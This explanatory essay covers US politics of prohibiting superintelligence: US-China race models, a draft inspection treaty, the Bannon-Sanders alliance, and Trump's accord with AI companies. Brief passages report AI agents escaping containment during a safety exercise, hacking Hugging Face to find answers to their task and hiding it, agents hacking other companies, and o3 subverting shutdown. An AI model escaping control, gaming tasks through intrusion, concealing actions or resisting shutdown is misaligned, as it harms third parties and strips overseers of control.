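If the winner keeps control, America should race whatever China does. It gets 10 instead of 5 if China stops, and 3 instead of 0 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 3, though each would get 5 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to stop, because each gains by breaking it.

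If the winner loses control, a country never gains by racing. America gets 5 if both countries stop and −100 if either races. Tegmark is right that a government that believed this would have no reason to race, but stopping would save it only if the other government believed the same.

Real governments are unsure which column they are in. Call the chance of losing control *p*, and assume it is the same whether one country races or both do. If China stops, America should race only when 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* is more than 5, or when *p* is below about 4.5 percent. If China races, America should race too whenever *p* is below 100 percent, because China's machine poses the same danger either way and racing gives America a chance of winning.

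With these payoffs, Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent makes racing the right choice. At Tegmark's 90 percent, or even at 10 or 20 percent, America should stop if it can be confident that China will. So a president who was very afraid of superintelligence could still race because he expected Xi to, and Xi could reason the same way about him. Even a frightened leader would need a reason to believe that the other side had stopped before he could reject the accelerationists' argument.

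### When would a ban be in a country's own interest?

Roussel and colleagues developed a fuller version of this game in May 2026. Two of the seven authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work for FLI, so this is a sympathetic test of FLI's proposal, but the team states its assumptions openly enough for anyone to check what follows from them.

In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries. A state that pauses and still wins has taken every precaution and causes no catastrophe. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of disasters on that scale at 10 percent or more.

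A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs *C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser does just as well, to 1, when the winner takes everything. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,q - 1$$

and to pause even while its rival races when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,q - 1.$$

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. *B*, the boost a state gets from racing, equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence. The next table evaluates the two formulas with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, unless the table gives another value. A figure of 2 means a state pauses once it thinks catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as victory would be good.

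| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 75% chance of winning | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Laggard with a 25% chance of winning | 2.9 | 13.8 |

If two evenly matched rivals put the figure below 1.6, both race, which the paper calls Preemption. If they put it above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In the wide range between, each pauses if the other does and races if the other races (Trust). When the leader is very far ahead, a fourth situation appears (Subversion), in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

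A ban can therefore serve a country's own interest, which is all the authors set out to show. The thresholds look low for a danger that includes human extinction. A government that considered extinction twenty times as bad as victory is good would pause in every situation in the table. Neither government has paused, so they presumably put the risk well below 15 percent or have never weighed it this way. The authors say that the room for a moratorium seems limited at present.

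The model makes stopping alone look better than it would be under FLI's prohibition. In it, a state that pauses against an evenly matched racing rival still has about an 18 percent chance of winning, and it then builds superintelligence with no risk. A country that obeyed the prohibition would not build superintelligence at all, so it would have no chance of winning, and pausing alone would not prevent the rival's catastrophe. The right-hand column therefore does not apply. The left-hand column, about pausing together, is the part that matters to FLI.

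The authors also argue that governments are growing more afraid, so a stable moratorium may be nearer than people assume. They cite American polls, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023 and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the next month. Trump has since revoked Biden's order. China signed the declaration, but most of the evidence concerns Western opinion, and a moratorium requires China's leaders to be afraid too. The authors expect adding more countries to the game to make a pause harder to sustain.

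### What each side would have to see

If most of the plausible range requires trust, an agreement has to provide a substitute for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, is a draft of such an agreement, meant to show what a prohibition like FLI's could look like in practice. Scher and colleagues agree with the accelerationists that America can't usefully stop alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between America and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

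The two countries would lead a coalition and sit together on its executive council, so it would not be the single unchecked enforcer that Ball feared. The main rule limits the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because methods improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models.

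Inspectors can check this rule because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would apply to a modest university laboratory as well as a secret weapons project. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, spying, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the machines. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of the monitoring.

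Research is much harder to police than chips because ideas can't be counted. A clever enough algorithm could let a few chips do what now takes many, so the agreement would also forbid some research and check compliance by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers. According to the paper, the scheme would have worked if governments had adopted it at once, but advances in AI could weaken it and the political will did not exist.

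They acknowledge the drawbacks. Inspections could leak secrets, people would lose useful technology, and the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That last drawback is a problem for Tegmark's reply. He told Beck's listeners that the race for dominance could go on without the suicide race, but both use the same chips and engineers, and this agreement would stop development before AI could automate AI research. America would have to give up much of the race for dominance to be sure of ending the suicide race. To support the agreement, Bannon would also have to tell his *War Room* audience that Beijing had a right to know what was happening inside American data centres.

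### Quarantine or treaty?

Bannon and Sanders gave opposite answers from the same stage in September 2026. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted America to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home. "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology," he said.

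"Every aspect" presumably includes American money for Chinese AI companies and American training for Chinese engineers. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, complains that America is a leading place for these engineers to study and that Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, is one of their main employers afterwards.

Sanders had been pursuing the other approach, cooperation with China, for months. In April, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), he brought together researchers from both countries to discuss cooperating on AI's "existential threat". Responsible Statecraft quotes Bessent attacking him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In May, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called for leading scientists to share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous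 behaviour.

The bill Sanders announced that September would direct the government to seek agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Castro's objection is therefore a little unfair, since Sanders doesn't expect China to stop merely because America does. But the bill would also ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI in the United States. If those measures took effect before any agreement with China, America would at first be stopping alone.

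The Daily Wire's attack on Sanders mentions that Chinese hackers spied on organisations in Alaska before, during and after the state governor's trade talks with China in 2018. That's a good reason not to accept a promise from Beijing, but a weaker objection to an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted on the assumption that both sides will want to cheat.

Trump's government has meanwhile talked to China, with modest results. The two leaders discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent, who had criticised Sanders seven months earlier, then returned from a summit in Shenzhen praising a deal with Xi that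 humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The deal doesn't limit what either country may build, but it does show that Beijing will negotiate about control, at least over weapons.

### Would cutting China off help?

The order Bannon proposes makes some sense. If China couldn't build a superintelligence, America could stop without fear of losing, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Chips are also the obvious place to apply pressure. Scher and colleagues' own plan includes export controls on chips and the supplies for making them.

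In Roussel and colleagues' model, a quarantine could make a pause either more or less likely. If both governments think catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good, they can agree to pause when they are evenly matched. But if a quarantine cuts China's chance of winning to 25 percent, China will race even if America pauses, because pausing would probably mean defeat, and America will then race too. If both instead think catastrophe would be five times as bad, they would still need to trust each other to pause when evenly matched. After the quarantine, America would pause whatever China did, and China would do best to pause too.

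In this model, a quarantine helps if both governments are already very frightened but does harm if they are only worried. Judging by their behaviour, neither is more than worried. A quarantine would probably also make them more hostile, so each would have more to fear from losing, and that fear raises every threshold in the model.

America could instead offer to lift the cut-off in return for inspections. China has long objected to the export controls, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over them was still unresolved after the November summit. Bannon did not describe his quarantine as something to bargain with. If he wants it to be complete and permanent, it gives Beijing no reason to let inspectors in.

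### How far behind is China?

China is much further behind in chips than in AI models. Bessent said in November 2026 that its chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A year earlier, Scher and colleagues had put its best AI company about six months behind the American ones. Chinese companies may be making good use of the chips they have and learning from what American companies do. They have also been getting foreign chips. PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from China. Three days later, on 16 November, the US government announced new restrictions on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI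 chips* (2026) reports that the restrictions were also meant to counter smuggling.

Bannon wanted to go further. Just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid allegations about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, Bannon texted the reporter of *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace* (Curi, 2026), "We need to actually cut OFF ALL THE CHIPS NOW." The leaks suggest that a real cut-off would hurt China more than the existing rules had. But the best chip Chinese companies could legally buy, Nvidia's H200, was already a second-tier product, and Bessent said they were ordering few because they were trying to build their own. A ban on legal sales would therefore block few purchases.

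China's position also somewhat weakens the case for racing. A Chinese company would need six months to reach the point where American companies had stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, and Chinese companies would have to get there with worse chips and nobody ahead of them to learn from. If America stopped alone, it would lose its lead, but it might notice that China was carrying on in time to start again. Roussel and colleagues can't test that possibility, because each country in their model chooses only once. Relying on a restart would be a gamble, since the American programme would no longer have a head start and would be under pressure to skimp on safety.

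There may be less time than that to agree on a treaty. Inspectors could track new advanced chips today because only a few companies make them. As China builds its own chip industry, inspectors would depend more and more on what Beijing chose to show them, and a quarantine would give China a strong reason to build faster.

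## Did the alliance last, and did it change policy?

The alliance outlasted the publicity around the statement. Bannon was still appearing beside progressives and AI safety campaigners in September 2026, though Beck had become much less active. By then Congress had refused a second time to override state AI laws. But Trump's government had neither banned anything nor adopted the milder rule that Bannon requested in May.

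### The second fight over preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again within a month of the statement. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. They wanted to head off new laws in New York and California. Trump had kept quiet during the July vote, but this time he publicly backed the measure, so Republicans could not oppose it without going against him.

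In early December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preempting state AI laws. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this a significant loss for Trump and Sacks, and listed important MAGA figures, state lawmakers and attorneys general among the opponents.

Bannon's share of the credit for this defeat is harder to work out than it was in July, when a senator changed sides after he spent a day attacking her deal. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* places him in a coalition with child safety groups, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Sanders. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* credits state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. With that many opponents, the measure might well have failed without him.

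Transformer argues that Scalise and Cruz had united these groups by offering no serious federal rules to replace the state ones. If so, a serious federal law could divide them again, because the populists disagree about what should replace the state laws. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Blackburn said Trump had asked her to introduce a bill creating a single federal rulebook. Joe Allen told Mitchell that he wanted the states to "throw sand in the gears" of the AI companies, which would be much harder under Blackburn's plan.

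On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that tried to bypass Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department has 90 days to list the most "onerous" laws, and states on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump's advisers must also draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

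An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government would have to win in court or put financial pressure on the states. AlterNet's *MAGA slams Trump for 'humiliating' and 'entirely unenforceable' assault on states' rights* quotes Bannon calling Trump's order "entirely unenforceable." Bannon blamed "tech bros" rather than Trump for turning the president's base against him. This was his usual approach, and it let him fight the policy without breaking with Trump.

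The opposition won some concessions. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the White House delayed an earlier draft after it leaked and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. Unlike the draft, the final order bars Trump's advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, or a state's own use of AI. Pro-family conservatives cared most about child safety, and Bannon had campaigned against data centres.

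Those limits apply only to the law that the advisers draft for Congress, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law in the meantime. There is also no exception for state laws on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, the subject closest to the statement.

### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, about ninety political, community and religious leaders and other public figures met secretly at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to discuss AI. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) places the meeting early in the month, while FLI dates it to 26 to 28 January. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organisers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Altman and Musk and invited unions, religious groups and civil society organisations instead.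 Before the 2025 statement, by contrast, Tegmark had written to the heads of the AI companies.

The meeting produced the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is much longer than the statement. It came out in March and has 33 principles under five headings. They include an off switch for powerful systems, criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm, labels on AI-generated content, and a ban on chatbots that foster addiction. *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* reports that more than 40 organisations backed it at its release.

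Bannon and Beck both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Allen, Steinhauser, Moore, Kim and Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who had called for a holy war against AI developers. Other signatories include Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California. Signing in March doesn't prove that any of them had been in New Orleans in January.

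New signatories on the left included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the head of the American Federation of Teachers, Randi Weingarten, and the Progressive Democrats of America. Acemoglu also signed, although in June 2025 he had dismissed many of the industry's warnings as marketing. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because much of the declaration is about jobs, monopolies and children, and would still make sense if superintelligence were impossible.

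The longer text covers several signers' concerns that the statement had left out. Under "Avoiding Concentration of Power", it opposes AI monopolies and says that major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support, which is close to Bannon's main complaint. It rejects legal personhood for AI, as Beck's draft constitutional amendment had a few weeks before the meeting. It also says that nobody should design an AI that *deserves* personhood, which Beck's draft didn't cover. There is no sign that FLI took its opposition to AI personhood from Beck, and others shared that view.

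FLI also put the statement's demand into the declaration, but with a weaker condition for lifting the ban, probably because of careless drafting. In the statement, the ban lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". In the declaration, they need only agree that it "can be done" that way. Scientists could meet that condition by finding a safe method, even if a hurried company then ignored it.

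The signers of the declaration committed themselves to less than its length suggests. They "agree with the spirit" of the principles, according to the sentence above the list, so Bannon and the teachers' union could both sign without accepting every item. The declaration also doesn't rank the principles, so it would give no guidance on whether to prefer safety or competition if a regulated monopoly turned out to be the safest way to build powerful AI.

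FLI published a poll of 1,004 likely voters with the declaration. The poll used almost the exact sentence from the statement, including the condition of public support, which the October 2025 survey had left out of its main question. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69 percent agreed with a prohibition on those terms and 9 percent disagreed. This poll was a better test of the statement than the October survey, but people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding sentences, and respondents didn't have to choose between a ban and something milder.

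### What Beck did after 2025

The declaration seems to be the last joint text that Beck signed. News reports on the populists' next letter, in May, name Bannon and several less famous signers but not Beck, who would have been an obvious name to mention if he had signed. He kept talking about superintelligence on air, told his audience to use AI as a personal staff, and attacked Sanders's plan for partial public ownership of the AI companies.

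If Beck saw the May letter, his politics may explain why he didn't sign it better than any loss of interest. The declaration he had been asked to endorse was a set of limits, much like his amendment. The May letter called for officials with the power to approve or reject a company's products, and Beck has distrusted that kind of power for as long as he has talked about AI regulation.

### From a ban to government approval

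In a letter in mid-May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Humans First, the group Allen had helped found, organised the letter. The group's chair was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

Steinhauser, Toscano and Van Beek of FLI also signed, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that about three dozen of the signers were church leaders. So more than half of the "MAGA allies" in the headlines were church leaders, and one signer, Van Beek, worked for the organisation behind the statement. People who suspect that effective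 altruists are manufacturing the populist campaign can point to him, but he signed openly, and his involvement does little to explain why the church leaders signed.

The letter compares AI with aviation and nuclear systems. It warns that the most powerful models can or soon will help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon said in Axios' *Scoop*, explaining that it called for "mandatory testing and government approval".

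Bannon was right that this was more specific than anything he had signed before, but it differed from the statement's demand. FLI's prohibition applies to development, so a company may not build a superintelligence. Under the Humans First proposal, a company could build any system and would need permission only to deploy it. The government would decide without needing the scientific consensus or public support that the statement requires, so it could approve a superintelligence that most Americans opposed.

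The letter is stricter than the statement in that it would cover models that companies were about to release in 2026, whereas the statement does not restrict existing AI. The letter could therefore have affected OpenAI and Anthropic within months, while a ban on superintelligence might not have affected them for years.

A release rule also does little about the loss of control that scientists worry about most, because a dangerous system could escape while its makers are still testing it. Roughly this happened in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. A government inspection of the finished product would have come too late to prevent this.

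Still, the letter's request to Trump was sensible, because his government was already discussing tests of powerful models but not a prohibition. Campaigners often ask for less than they want when they think the smaller request might succeed. But the people who signed only the letter had not agreed to a ban on superintelligence, so counting them as supporters of one would exaggerate the alliance's size.

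### Six days in May

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI testing on Thursday 21 May, about six days after Humans First sent the letter. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported the order. Executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony when Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

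Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who no longer worked at the White House, had all called Trump that day. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary tests would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make them compulsory, which was what Bannon had just asked for.

This is the clearest test of the populists' influence in 2026, and they lost. They had asked for mandatory approval, but after a few phone calls Trump declined to sign even a voluntary scheme. The letter did not prompt the draft either. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, and Kahn traces the idea to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had restricted access to it.

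The letter also came out when its main idea was already losing support. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the FDA's approval of medicines, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had publicly rebuked him. Axios noted when it published the letter that even officials who liked testing had backed away from government approval. The populists may have been trying to revive an idea that the White House had just dropped.

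Trump's government nevertheless restricted or delayed several models in the following weeks because of what they could do, although it had no general rule for releases. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In June the government also said it would ask companies to submit models with advanced hacking skills for voluntary cybersecurity tests.

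A populist could call that a partial victory, since officials had shown they would hold back a powerful model. But they did it case by case, without a published standard, whereas Bannon had asked for a regular procedure. Lawfare quotes Ball calling this sort of arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Ball had opposed a licensing regime in the debate with Tegmark, so he and Bannon disliked the same policy for nearly opposite reasons.

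### Bannon and Sanders in September

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, Bannon complained to Rozen and Alper of Reuters, in a report of 6 August, that AI companies and government staff were "too cozy". He called himself "the anti-deep state, anti-administrative state guy", then asked for "at least a rudimentary framework" of regulation. Kremer told them that the industry had built "a moat around the White House".

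The reporters describe political donations that form part of that moat. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and the political committee MAGA Inc. Greg Brockman and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025, and Andreessen's firm and its founders gave $12 million after Trump's second inauguration. Donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them, so the money doesn't prove they bought a policy. But it helps explain why Sacks's friends could reach Trump by phone, while Kremer wrote an open letter.

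FLI brought the two wings of the alliance together on 15 September at an event in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders called the regulation of AI "as American as apple pie" and Trump's ignorance of it "truly embarrassing". Bannon, the leading speaker from the populist right, still took the stage after him, and Curi reports that he said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

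They agreed that the companies had too much power and the government too little control, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a treaty, while Bannon wanted a quarantine. Curi reports that the speakers generally wanted stronger safeguards, but not necessarily the same ones. The statement had avoided such arguments by not specifying a policy. By the time of the assembly, Sanders had announced a bill, and his allies on the right had to decide whether they could support it.

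### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill resembles the statement in name and purpose but in little else.

| | The statement | The bill |
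|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so; also AI capable of disempowering humanity |
| Length of the ban | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Permanent |
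| Other advanced AI | No restriction | A pause until a new regulator has rules and a review process |
| Enforcement | Not specified | A cabinet-level agency, up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Not specified | International agreements, work with allies, and export controls |

The first row matters most. Suppose an AI system does most office work about as well as an average professional but is worse than the best scientists, lawyers and negotiators. It would fall well short of superintelligence as the statement defines it, but it would probably count under the wording in Sanders and Casar's bill summary, because it would match people across a broad range of tasks. The summary's wording is closer to what most researchers call AGI.

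On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which Brockman said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill could have banned a product OpenAI was already selling. The new agency would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so OpenAI might have had to delete Astra. FLI wrote its preamble to avoid this, and Beck, who tells single mothers to use AI for tutoring and legal advice, would surely object.

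Sanders and Casar's documents differ on the threshold. Their summary uses "match or exceed", but the press release from Sanders's office describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". The release also includes systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In Palisade's 2025 experiment, o3 did something like that, and nobody thinks o3 was a superintelligence. Lawmakers would need to settle which systems the law covers before anyone could obey it, particularly if breaking it could mean 20 years in prison.

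The second half of the definition is more promising. It covers AI systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. Tegmark and Ball had come closest to agreeing on a rule of this kind. The second half also fits what the scientists mean by losing control, and unlike the first half, it doesn't require anyone to decide how many tasks count as a broad range.

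The bill's permanent ban also goes further than the statement. If Bengio and his colleagues one day learned to build a safe superintelligence, they could go ahead with public support under the statement, but under the bill they would first have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. The practical difference may be small, since voters can elect a Congress that would repeal the ban, but scientists would no longer have a formal role in the decision.

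Sanders is closer to Bannon on this point than FLI is, since Bannon's religious objection has no time limit. The bill also includes export controls, which Bannon wants to use against China. But neither Bannon nor Beck appears to have endorsed the bill, and Sanders and Casar announced it without a Republican sponsor.

The new agency is probably one reason. A cabinet department that could shut down a company goes far beyond Bannon's "rudimentary framework," and Beck would see such a department as a danger in itself. Republicans in Congress also faced an election and a president who disliked the idea. In January, Allen had told Mitchell that Sanders might team up with Blackburn or Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, on AI, but Sanders announced his ban with another progressive.

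Some Republicans did support weaker measures. On the same day, Mike Lawler of New York and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had already ignored OpenAI's rules, so voluntary guidelines seem unlikely to make much difference in the most serious cases.

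### The White House Accord

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised to develop advanced AI responsibly and to accept internal and external reviews of it, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing Newsweek.

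The accord is weaker than its name suggests. It doesn't prohibit superintelligence in the statement's sense, and since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, it isn't specifically about machines that surpass people. Newsweek's commentary objected that morality is a poor way to regulate companies. A public promise can still be useful, because journalists and employees can hold a company to it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already promised to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and Sanders's office complained that none of them had done much to follow through.

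About four days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members. Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos. Vance had claimed in 2025 to belong to both the populists and the technologists, so his membership doesn't show which group had won.

The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are settled.

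An outside auditor is a real change from a company checking itself, but it falls well short of what Bannon requested in May. His letter asked for a compulsory test and a government official who could refuse permission, while the accord relies on voluntary promises and auditors the companies hire. An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but the company can still release it.

### Did the populists cause any of this?

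The best evidence for their influence comes from Congress. In both preemption fights, conservative opposition made the measure too politically damaging for Republican leaders, and in December it probably helped win exceptions in Trump's order. Blocking a clause in a large bill is relatively easy, because its supporters need a majority, while its opponents only need to make it harder to keep than to drop. The populists never had enough allies to pass a law of their own.

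They did worse at the White House, where Trump could decide alone and Sacks could call him. In January, Bannon told Mitchell that the accelerationists were on paper by far the strongest group in the fight. His listeners heard a less candid account the same day, in which three coalitions opposed one.

The alliance's influence on the accord is the hardest to judge. The accord came two weeks after the Pro-Human Assembly and only four months after Trump had refused a voluntary testing order, so something had changed his mind. Public pressure from his own supporters may have contributed. But they had also pressed him in May, when he did the opposite, and several other things had happened since then.

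More capable models had alarmed officials, including those who did not listen to *War Room*. Mythos had prompted the draft order in the spring, and officials held back later models over similar abilities. After the hacking incidents in July, Trump said he was looking at controls on AI, though Rozen and Alper describe the government's initial response as limited. In September, Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a joint slowdown, and public concern rose. By the end of the month, the companies had reasons to want an agreement with the White House, if only to avoid something stricter.

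Public opinion is probably the weakest of these explanations for the timing. Large majorities had wanted AI to slow down since 2023, but no president of either party had forced it to. Opinion may explain why Trump wanted to be seen doing something, but the incidents and resignations better explain why he acted that September.

The accord's content also suggests that Bannon did not shape it. If he had, it would presumably have included mandatory testing, which he had specifically demanded, or some action against the companies' power. Trump instead chose reviews under a voluntary agreement. That is much closer to the position of Sacks, who was telling the companies that autumn to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. Trump would very likely have signed something like it even if Bannon had never taken up the subject.

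Bannon may still have had an effect. Without him, Trump could more easily have treated the alarm as a Democratic campaign. AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns* reports that Bannon also told his podcast audience that AI could "crush the working class", and that Trump's support for it would lead to major Republican losses in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election. Officials could have taken this threat seriously without saying so, which makes this sort of influence difficult to trace.

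The threat is less convincing because polls found that MAGA voters were less worried about AI than Trump's other voters. Trump had little reason to fear that they would desert him over AI, and he could satisfy some of the worried ones with an accord that put very little burden on the companies.
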